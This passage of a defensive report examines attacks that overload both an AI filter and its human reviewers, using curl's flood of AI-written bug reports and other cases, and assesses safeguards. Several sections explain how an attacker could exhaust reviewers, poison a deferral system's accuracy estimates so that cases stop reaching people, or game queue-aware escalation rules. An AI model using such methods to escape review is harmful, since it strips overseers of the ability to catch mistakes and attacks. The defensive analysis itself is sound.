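The campaign's greater output has not caused more disruption everywhere. SEECheck's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that the campaign continues but affects fact-checkers considerably less than it did, particularly in Southeast Europe, because they are more aware of it and have better digital security. SEECheck is a network of fact-checkers, so its report is closer to a victim's account, whereas CheckFirst counted what the campaign sent.

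### Vulnerability reports to curl

curl is a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet. It runs on billions of devices, but in 2025 a team of seven people, most of whom worked on curl part-time, reviewed the reports of security flaws. In 2019 the project introduced a bug bounty, which pays people who find genuine flaws. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 of them.

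By then, anyone could ask a language model to write a convincing report. Daniel Stenberg leads the project, and his posts are the main source for this case. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-written reports, and that only about 5% described real vulnerabilities.

A fake report can take a long time to rule out. The slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) include one about a crash in a function that does not exist, with made-up output from a debugging tool as proof. In 2025, each submission to curl took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Eight arrived in one week that July, requiring at least 12 hours of work. Some team members have only about three hours a week for curl, so 12 hours would use up the weekly time of four of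 them.

After milder measures failed, the project ended the bounty at the start of 2026. LWN reports that it did so because there was too much slop.

#### Better reports and more work

By spring the worthless reports had practically disappeared, but reports were still arriving in large numbers. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that submissions were coming in about twice as fast as in 2025 and that the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had risen to 15–16%. In May the average passed one report a day, according to a Stenberg post quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026). On one day that month the team received 18 reports, which Stenberg, in *Daniel's week* (18 May 2026), compares to two months' worth two years earlier.

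A team's workload can grow even as the precision of reports improves. At two reports a week and 5% precision, as in early 2025, the team would find one vulnerability every ten weeks and reject about two reports a week. At seven reports a week and 15% precision, it would find about one vulnerability a week but reject about six reports, three times as many as before.

Many of those reports identify ordinary bugs, so reading them is not wasted effort. But assessing each issue takes hours to days, according to Stenberg's slides, and better reports take longer, although the repair is usually quick. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he complains that every report now runs to hundreds of lines and is often repetitive.

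People who run similar AI tools find the same flaws. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* describes different people reporting the same flaw several days in a row. The maintainer of another project, HAProxy, has seen this too. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js were among those who confirmed the wider trend. People from more than 25 projects also confirmed it when Stenberg asked on social media, though he calls the poll unscientific.

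By 9 October, the curl team had a record 24 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of that date. In an email of 24 October, he wrote that the team had received about ten new reports a day for several days. If each report took four hours of work, ten a day would keep five people busy full-time. Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that all key maintainers felt overloaded and that he saw no end to the flood.

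The largest single batch came by invitation. curl had joined a free scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic, and on 5 November it received one email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The finding that was completely wrong had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Forty-one of the 45 findings identified a real problem, but the scanner had labeled all of them vulnerabilities. Two weeks after the email, the team had given every finding an initial verdict and still had eleven bugs to deal with. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

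#### The quality of curl's decisions

Overload could make the team miss a serious flaw, dismiss a real one or take too long. curl handles much of this work in public, so its decisions are easier to check than those of a company's security team. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg explains how anyone can challenge a verdict on a minor report.

The best evidence that the team still recognises serious flaws comes from September 2026. On the 15th it received a report of one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time, confirmed it within hours, and then brought the next release forward by two weeks. This is a single case, and the report was unusually good, but it suggests that reviewers under heavy load can still spot an urgent case when the evidence is clear.

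Reporters can also appeal a dismissal to an outside body. One appealed to MITRE in February 2026 because curl had refused to list a bug as a vulnerability, and MITRE agreed with curl in June. The curl team had to explain the same decision three times in the process, so an appeal can add to a team's workload even when the original decision was right.

The clearer harm was delay. In July 2026 the team accepted no vulnerability reports so that its members could rest. Stenberg acknowledged that an emergency would have to wait until August unless someone reported it through a paid support contract.

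curl has also raised its standard for a vulnerability and now classifies more of the unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. Stenberg links this partly to the volume of reports. Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts something similar, since its reviewers examine fewer doubtful cases as the queue grows. But Stenberg also says that AI tools find strange combinations of settings that no real user would choose, which would be a reason for the change even without a queue. The change makes precision harder to compare over time, because some reports the team rejected in November might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

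### An attacker or a crowd

Nobody appears to have set out to exhaust curl's maintainers. Some reporters wanted the reward, and Stenberg thought that many sincerely believed they were helping. Each sent only a report or two, but together they created the kind of load a deliberate attacker would aim for.

A crowd like this can form because reports now cost far less to produce than to review. Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, a security company. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would have cost $128,000, about 400 times as much. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the arithmetic is sound if the review time is realistic.

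The victim's options depend on whether the flood is deliberate. A company that traces a flood of feints to one attacker can block the source and discard everything it sent. curl could ban a reporter, but Stenberg points out that the same person can open a new account and that a thousand others remain. The team also can't discard the reports, because the September vulnerability came from an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner that later produced 45 mostly trivial findings. Rejecting everything from that scanner would have saved the team weeks of work but left a serious flaw in place.

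Changing what people gain from a report seems a more promising way to deal with a crowd, though even that is uncertain. Junk reports vanished soon after curl stopped paying reporters, but Stenberg attributes the improvement mainly to better AI tools, because many other projects saw the same change.

Reviewers may be unable to tell a deliberate flood from an accidental one. If one in 20 of curl's reports were sent to waste the team's time, those reports would look like the rest. An attacker could also benefit from a flood without adding to it. Stenberg warns that as backlogs grow, malicious people can find the same flaws with the same tools and exploit them before an overloaded project fixes them.

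### How close the cases come to a dual attack

| Case | Who received the flood | AI or automatic filter | Was exhaustion the aim? | Size | Decision at risk | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stick, 2001 | Network security staff | Intrusion detector with fixed rules | Yes, for people and machine | 60,000 alarms in the tool's description | Which alarm to investigate | *Fun with Packets*, tests only |
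| Uber, 2022 | One contractor | Automatic login check | Probably | Number of prompts unknown | Whether to approve a login | Uber |
| Email bombing, 2024–25 | Individual employees | Ordinary mail filters at most | Partly, and to make the call believable | Up to 3,000 emails in 45 minutes | Whether to trust a caller | Sophos, through CyberScoop |
| Operation Overload, since at least early 2024 | Over 800 newsrooms and research groups | None known | Yes, according to researchers, along with publicity | Over 700 emails from September 2024 to June 2025 | Which stories to check and publish | CheckFirst, SEECheck |
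| curl, 2025–26 | A small team of maintainers | AI checks proposed code, but people assess the reports | No | From two reports a week to about ten a day at the peak | Whether a flaw is real, and how urgent | Stenberg |

None of the five meets the full definition of a DDoD attack, in which someone deliberately exhausts both the AI and the people. Stick comes closest, because its floods overloaded the detector's computer and left staff with more alarms than they could check, and its author intended both effects. But the detectors matched traffic against fixed rules instead of using a trained model, and the evidence comes from tests.

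The Uber and email attacks targeted individual people. In Operation Overload and at curl, AI helped create the floods, but no AI decided which cases to escalate to the reviewers. No one in any of these cases designed inputs to make a model's output uncertain, which is the central step in Tag and colleagues' attack.

The attack therefore has no confirmed real-world example, but five cases are far too few to show that it has never happened. To report one, an organisation would have to notice that its AI had slowed down or lost confidence, connect this with its reviewers' backlog, establish that somebody had caused both, and decide to publish the result. It could easily blame the AI's problem on a technical fault and the backlog on a busy week.

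### What incident reports exaggerate and what they miss

Incident reports make attacks look more successful than they are, because failures rarely become news. Suppose attackers bombard 1,000 employees with login prompts and ten accept. The public might hear only about those ten and conclude that the method nearly always works, although 99% of the targets resisted. Uber's account shows that prompt bombing can succeed, but it provides no success rate. Sophos' count of attempts is more useful for estimating one, but the calculation also requires the number of attempts that succeeded.

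How serious an attack appears also depends on who describes it. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and researchers who uncover a campaign tend to count what the attackers sent, which is easier to measure than the time their targets lost. Operation Overload looks alarming when judged by the number of organisations and fakes involved, but much less so in SEECheck's account of how it affected its work. Victims have interests too. Uber published its account while the investigation was still under way and had reasons to stress what the attacker had not reached. Stenberg has complained publicly about the load for more than a year, partly to persuade the people who submit reports and the platform they use to change, though the reports that curl has made public allow others to check many of his claims.

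Other losses never appear in reports. Uber credits its own monitoring with identifying the intrusion quickly, but the attacker also made no effort to hide and posted a message to the whole company on Slack. An intruder who tried to hide might have gone undetected for longer. A newsroom that spends a day on a fake video cannot say which true story it would have covered instead.

Even curl, which publishes more than most, has this gap. Its figures show how many reports the team confirmed, but a real vulnerability that a tired reviewer dismissed would count as a correct rejection unless the reporter objected or somebody found the flaw again. Duplicate reports waste much of the team's time, but they may help here because a flaw that several people report is harder to overlook. Few other reviewers get that second chance, since a malicious email or a manipulated scan usually arrives only once.

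## Safeguards and how far they have been tested

Nobody appears to have tested a safeguard against an attack that slows an AI and overloads its reviewers at the same time. Researchers and security teams have tested some measures separately, often only in simulations. The table lists the main measures in the order they affect a case.

| Where it acts | Safeguard | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
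| Intake | Limits per sender, identity checks, fees | Field use, mostly against ordinary floods |
| AI | Caps on time, tokens and tool calls | Field use in a security team that was not under attack |
| Hand-off | Grouping similar cases | Mostly public test data and simulated attacks |
| Hand-off | Playing down some alerts | Simulation |
| Hand-off | Deferral rules that account for the queue | Mathematical proofs and simulations |
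| Reviewers | Letting the AI decide low-risk cases | An experiment with planted mistakes |
| Reviewers | Load sensors and known-answer cases | Proposals, borrowed from other settings |
| After the decision | Random re-checks | No direct test |

In the earlier example, the team of five reviewers usually receives 100 escalations a day and can decide only 120. The attack's 100 crafted inputs add 80 more, so these measures would have to make up a shortfall of 60 a day.

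### Limits at intake

A limit on how many inputs each sender may submit works only if new identities are hard to get. With a limit of five a day, an attacker needs 20 accounts to send 100 inputs. The team reaches full capacity at 20 hostile escalations, or 25 crafted inputs, so it must keep the attacker to fewer than five accounts. Identity checks, such as a confirmed phone number, make each account more expensive, but an attacker can get around them with stolen accounts.

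With a refundable deposit of €5 per input, 100 crafted inputs a day would cost the attacker €500 a day. But somebody has to judge every submission before returning the money, so a deposit may discourage a flood but wouldn't reduce the work if one came anyway. It would also be a bad idea for emergency loans, where applicants are short of money.

The closest field evidence on charging for reports comes from curl, which instead stopped paying for them, though it is unclear how much this helped. A limit per sender would have done little at curl because most people sent only one or two reports.

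Limits can also shut out honest users. Everyone in a hospital or university may share one internet address, so a limit per address would treat them as a single sender. The team could put inputs above the limit in a second queue instead of rejecting them, and review them when it has time. Honest heavy users would then wait longer but still get a decision. However, the review of any real threat in that queue would also be delayed.

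Sponge inputs get around limits on the number of requests, so limiting each sender's computing time would work better. Tag and colleagues describe another attack, by Boucher and colleagues, that alters text with invisible characters, look-alike letters from other alphabets, and control codes that reorder or delete characters. The text looks normal to a person but misleads the model. A service could clean up such text before the AI reads it, but some languages, including Persian, need certain invisible characters for correct spelling.

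Limiting the AI's inputs may not be enough, because in the model of human oversight by Ditz and colleagues, users can also report problems directly to the overseers. That channel needs its own limit. Ditz and colleagues recommend intrusion detection systems to protect the whole set-up. These can detect a break-in, but somebody has to review their alerts, and attackers have known how to flood these systems since at least 2001.

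### Caps on computation

A cap on processing time limits the damage each sponge input can do. In Shumailov and colleagues' test of Azure's translator, some translations ran for 6 seconds. A cap at ten times the normal duration would have stopped any translation still running after 10 milliseconds. An attacker who knows the cap can still use almost ten times the normal processing time by staying just below it.

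Tighter caps also stop more legitimate cases. If the AI in the example stops the slowest 0.5% of the 1,900 cases it normally settles, about ten more cases a day go to the reviewers. Their utilisation rises from 83% to about 92%, and the average delay doubles from 12 to 24 minutes according to the simple queue formula. The team could reduce this extra delay by setting separate caps for short messages and long documents.

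Language models also need a cap on tokens, and agents need one on tool calls. Both caps should cover the whole task, including any agents that an agent starts, because otherwise each new agent would get a fresh allowance.

The team also has to decide what happens to a case that reaches the cap. Sending it straight to a person is risky, as the earlier example of 190 timed-out cases showed. If the system instead retried those cases on a separate server and settled nine in ten, only 19 would reach the reviewers, bringing their total to 119, just within capacity.

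The default for cases that fail again should depend on the harm. A payment system can refuse a large order, while a hospital should put a scan in the normal reading queue without the AI's result. OWASP recommends granting AI agents only the permissions a task requires. This limits the damage when a tired reviewer approves something harmful, though it doesn't shorten the queue.

Banstola and colleagues studied an AI assistant with such a cap in a university security team. Nobody was trying to exhaust the team, so the study does not show how well the cap would work during an attack.

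### Grouping similar cases

When an attacker produces many inputs with the same method, they may be similar enough for software to group. A reviewer can then make one decision for each group. If the 80 hostile escalations fall into eight groups of ten, the team has 100 ordinary cases and eight groups to review. Those 108 reviews take up 90% of its capacity, and the average delay settles at about 20 minutes.

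If the software can group only 40 of the 80 cases, the team must review 100 ordinary cases, four groups of ten and 40 single cases. That is 144 reviews, or 120% of capacity, so the backlog still grows without limit. With groups of this size, the software has to group at least 67 of the 80 for the team to keep up.

This calculation optimistically counts each group as one ten-minute review. If the reviewer reads two cases from each of the eight groups, the total rises to 116 reviews. Reading three from each raises it to 124, which again exceeds the team's capacity.

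An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious message among nine harmless ones. A reviewer who reads two of the ten has a 20% chance of opening the malicious one. Grouping is safer when the cases share the feature that determines the verdict. For example, emails that link to the same web address are safer to decide together than emails with similar wording but different links.

The attacker could also vary the inputs so that they do not form groups, which is easy if a language model writes them. Existing research gives little indication of how well grouping would then work. Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, 30 combine related alerts into larger incidents. The studies compared in detail rely overwhelmingly on public test data or simulated attacks, and Ndichu and colleagues name resistance to deliberate evasion as a persistent gap in the field.

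### Reviewing the most harmful cases first

If the team cannot review everything, it can start with the cases that could do the most harm. When it reviews cases in random order, it catches six of the ten real threats on average. A perfect ranking would put all ten among the first 120 cases, and the reviewers would catch nine, as they do on an ordinary day.

But a ranking can also cause reviewers to catch fewer threats. If the attacker's 80 decoys look serious enough to all rank first, the reviewers have time for only 40 of the 100 ordinary cases. On average, they would open four real threats and catch 3.6, far fewer than with a random order. A team could limit this loss by reserving some time for randomly chosen cases.

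Ndichu and colleagues recommend comparing any new method of ranking alerts with sorting by severity, and judging it only on the top-ranked alerts that analysts can handle in a day. This is sensible, because a method that ranks 10,000 alerts well on average may still put the wrong ones in the 120 that analysts have time for.

Huang and Zhu's RADAMS software, which makes some alerts less noticeable, could hide the real attack from the operator if the attacker knows its pattern. It could play down three of the next six alerts at random instead of always the next three, so an attack sent directly after a feint would have only a 50% chance of being played down. The software should also keep every alert it plays down so someone can check it later. Nobody has tested either change against an attacker.

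### A deferral rule that accounts for the queue

A fixed confidence threshold escalates a doubtful case whether there are two cases in the queue or 200. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose a rule that becomes more selective as the queue grows. They developed it for social media platforms, where human review is scarce. In 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month.

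In their model, the AI decides at once whether to leave a post up or remove it. It can also escalate the post to a reviewer, who may later reverse the decision. It escalates if:

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

Here *r* is the expected loss per minute if the AI's decision stands, *ℓ* is how many minutes the post stays relevant, and *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant *β* sets the weight of the loss relative to the queue. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(*Kℓ*), where *K* is the number of types and *ℓ* is the longest lifetime of any type.

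Suppose there are four types of post, each relevant for 10,000 minutes (about a week), and a wrong decision costs one unit per minute. Then *β* is 1/200. If a post has a 50% chance of being harmful, *r* is 0.5 and the left side of the rule equals 25, so the AI escalates the post unless more than 25 of its type are waiting. If the chance is 10%, the AI leaves the post up and the left side equals 5. A flood therefore cuts off review for the safer posts first.

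#### What the rule gains

Lykouris and Weng compare the rule with simpler policies. In one example, a post arrives every period, but the reviewers can finish only one every two periods on average. The best possible policy would review half of the posts promptly and avoid half of the total loss. A policy that never sends posts to human review avoids none of the loss, and one that sends every post in order of arrival avoids at most a third in the long run, because the queue becomes so long that reviewers see most posts too late.

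A fixed threshold can do as badly as no human review if all posts fall outside the range it escalates. The queue-aware rule also falls short of the ideal, but the gap grows only with the square root of the posts' lifetime. Lykouris and Weng prove that no fixed, non-random policy can improve on this growth rate in every case. In their simulations, the rule also does better than rules that ignore the queue. However, they assume that reviewers never make mistakes, and they do not model an attacker.

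#### How an attacker might respond

The rule counts waiting posts of the same type, so an attacker could make each post seem to belong to a new type. The count for each type would stay near zero, and the AI would escalate nearly all of the posts. A similar problem arises without an attack when there are very many types. Lykouris and Weng address it by grouping types that take about equally long to review and counting all the posts waiting in each group.

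Another weakness is the order of review. Reviewers take their next post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly they can review that type. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, the AI still has to learn how harmful videos are, but text posts always have the longer queue. The reviewers then almost certainly never see a video, so the AI leaves every video up, never learning that 95% of them are harmful. An attacker could try to create this situation with a flood of borderline text posts.

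To prevent it, Lykouris and Weng give priority in the queue to one post at a time from a type the AI has too little data on. This would help the AI learn to remove videos, but the AI would then also remove the 5% that are harmless.

#### Learning when to trust the AI

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a similar problem for language models. Their rule escalates an answer if the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of a review, including the extra delay for later cases. The system uses the reviewers' verdicts to learn how often the model is right at each confidence level, but it gets verdicts only for the cases it escalates.

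In the tests, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each case in the queue. The reviewers finish a case in 35% of rounds. With these values, the ideal rule never escalates an answer that has more than about a 69% chance of being right, even when the queue is empty. It becomes more selective as the queue grows, and escalates nothing when the queue reaches its limit of eight cases. An attacker who could keep the queue full would therefore prevent any new answers from being sent to human review.

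The tests also show that a model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. On medical exam questions, when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller 68%. Compared with the ideal rule, a rule that took the confidence score at face value lost 20 to 65 times as much as the best learning method did.

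An attacker could corrupt what the system learns about the model's accuracy. For example, if the model gets 50 of 100 ordinary low-confidence cases right, an attacker could add 400 inputs that it classifies correctly but with low confidence, raising its measured accuracy at that level to 90%. The system would then stop escalating low-confidence cases, although the model still gets half of the ordinary ones wrong. The mistake would go undetected because nobody would review those cases. Saketos and colleagues do not consider such an attack.

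#### Limits for each reviewer

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, limit how many cases each expert receives in a given period, such as a day. This would stop an attacker from sending one specialist an unlimited number of cases.

A monthly limit can miss overload that a daily limit would catch. The team in the example can decide 120 cases a day, or 2,400 over 20 working days. If it receives 180 cases on two days and 100 on each of the other 18, the total is 2,160, or 90% of its monthly capacity, even though the load on those two days was 50% above daily capacity.

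Reviewers can become less accurate as they work through cases, and fixed limits don't account for this. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) address the problem in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical workload is 50. Their system, FALCON, counts how many cases the person has already decided and gives more of the later ones to the AI. It also keeps the person's total workload between a lower and an upper limit.

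FALCON outperformed other deferral methods on four sets of images, including slides of colon tissue, but the reviewers were simulated. One example reviewer starts at 80% accuracy, quickly improves to 95%, and then declines towards 50%, with half of that decline complete after 50 cases in a session of 100. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues took the general shape of the accuracy curve from psychology research and did not measure it on people working with the system. Their simulated reviewers do not recover until the next session.

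An attacker could exploit the case count by sending a flood of cases early in the shift. FALCON would then treat the reviewer as tired and let the AI decide more of the later cases, including the attacker's target. The count is also a poor measure of how demanding the cases were, since 50 obvious decoys would add as much to it as 50 difficult scans.

### Reducing the reviewers' workload

The AI would have to settle 72 of the 180 escalated cases itself to bring utilisation down to 90%. This does little harm if most of those 72 are the attacker's decoys. But if the decoys look risky and the AI settles 72 ordinary cases instead, people will review all 80 decoys and only 28 of the 100 ordinary cases.

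Automated decisions also give the attacker a new target. If only orders of €50,000 or more need a manager's approval, a fraudster can split a €90,000 order into two of €45,000. Adding up each supplier's orders over a week would catch this, but attackers could still make a case look harmless in other ways. Automation also removes the chance that a person will catch the AI's mistake. In Bono's trial, analysts caught about half of the malicious emails that the AI missed. It therefore makes sense to automate only decisions that are easy to reverse.

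Extra staff are safer but expensive. Three more trained reviewers would raise capacity to 192 cases, and the team would run at 94% utilisation on the day of the attack. The team could also have its existing staff spend six hours a day on these cases instead of four. That would provide exactly the 180 reviews needed, but their other work would have to wait and they would probably tire.

A ten-minute rest break every hour would also reduce the team's capacity from 120 cases to 100, leaving none to spare even on an ordinary day. A sixth reviewer would bring it back to 120. The vigilance research that Tag and colleagues cite suggests that breaks could help, but it does not show how much accuracy they would restore during an attack.

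### Noticing when reviewers are overloaded

Tag and colleagues suggest monitoring the reviewers as well as the servers. Sensors in the room or worn on the body could detect high mental load, falling attention and stress. The system would then hold back interruptions or give the person more help from the AI. More help could backfire if the AI is also under attack, because hurried people already accept more of its mistakes.

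Tag and colleagues recognise that this means the AI is observing people, which raises difficult questions. Staff may reasonably fear that an employer will use stress data against them. A team can avoid much of this problem by measuring the work instead, since the queue's software can record the backlog and the time spent on each case. Reporting these figures for the whole team and keeping them out of performance reviews would give staff less reason to hide that they are tired. The figures measure fatigue less directly, but they show whether the team is falling behind.

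Another suggested safeguard is to look for unusual patterns in past decisions. These patterns can be misleading, because a flood of cases changes them even if people work as well as before. A perfect reviewer who dismisses 90 of 100 cases on an ordinary day would dismiss 170 of 180, or 94%, during the attack.

#### Cases with known answers

Companies that pay many people online to do small tasks often include "golden questions", whose answers the companies already know. Tag and colleagues propose using these to check reviewers' performance during an attack. Reviewers' scores on these questions, unlike the dismissal rate, do not depend on how many harmless cases the attacker sends.

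Six known threats a day would take up 5% of the example team's capacity. If reviewers normally catch 90% of threats, they will miss two or more of the six on about one day in nine. If their hit rate falls to 60%, this will happen on about three days in four. Two or more misses in a day would therefore be a useful warning sign, though not proof that something is wrong.

The known cases have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them and take more care with them. They also need regular updates, because old examples are a poor measure of how well people spot a new kind of attack. Tag and colleagues did not test the idea on a team under load.

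### Re-checking closed cases

A second reviewer has to re-examine a random sample of the cases that the team dismissed or the AI closed by itself, because known cases can't show which real threats the team has missed. An attacker cannot predict which cases will be in the sample.

Small samples give slow results, however. If the team hurries through all 180 cases with a hit rate of 75%, it dismisses an average of 2.5 real threats a day. Twelve careful re-checks a day would find about one of these every six working days. Normally the team misses one threat a day, and the same number of re-checks would find about one every eight days. The difference is too small for the team to detect an attack while it is happening.

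Re-checks are more useful for finding gaps that would otherwise last for months. In the systems of Lykouris and Weng and of Saketos and colleagues, the AI learns only from cases that people review, so random re-checks could also correct anything false it learned from an attack. But the AI closes so many cases that re-checking just 1% of the 1,900 it closes each day would take 19 reviews, almost all of the team's spare capacity. A team that cannot do this every day could instead take a larger sample after a flood, from the cases closed while it was busiest.

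### A procedure for testing a team

An organisation can run a planned flood to find out how its own team responds. The test should use copies of past cases on a separate system, so that no real patient or customer has to wait. Staff should know about the test in advance and agree to it, but not know which cases belong to the flood.

1. **Measure normal capacity.** Record how many cases arrive, how long each review takes and how large the backlog is over several ordinary days. Have independent experts establish the right answers for the test cases.
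2. **Prepare the flood.** Write some inputs that slow the AI and others that it escalates. Mix in known threats, but keep them about as rare as they are in normal work, because people find frequent threats easier to spot.
3. **Run four versions.** Test the team with no attack, with a slow AI, with extra escalations, and with both at once. Vary the order, so that practice does not distort the comparison.
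4. **Follow every case.** Record the AI's processing time and confidence, whether it escalated the case, when a reviewer opened and closed it, and the verdict.
5. **Compare the results.** Calculate the hit rate, precision, delay and backlog for each version. Also include two measures from Ndichu and colleagues, the share of cases nobody decided and the fall in accuracy since the start of the shift.
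6. **Repeat the test with safeguards.** Tell the people who write the flood how each safeguard works, so that they can try to get around it.

Measuring the hit rate requires the most data. Reliably detecting a drop from 90% to 75% takes about 100 known threats in each version. At ten threats a day, each version takes ten days and all four take 40. A shorter test can still measure delay and backlog, which depend on hundreds of cases instead of a few threats. It can also show whether the backlog clears once the flood stops, as long as the team keeps recording until the queue returns to its normal length.
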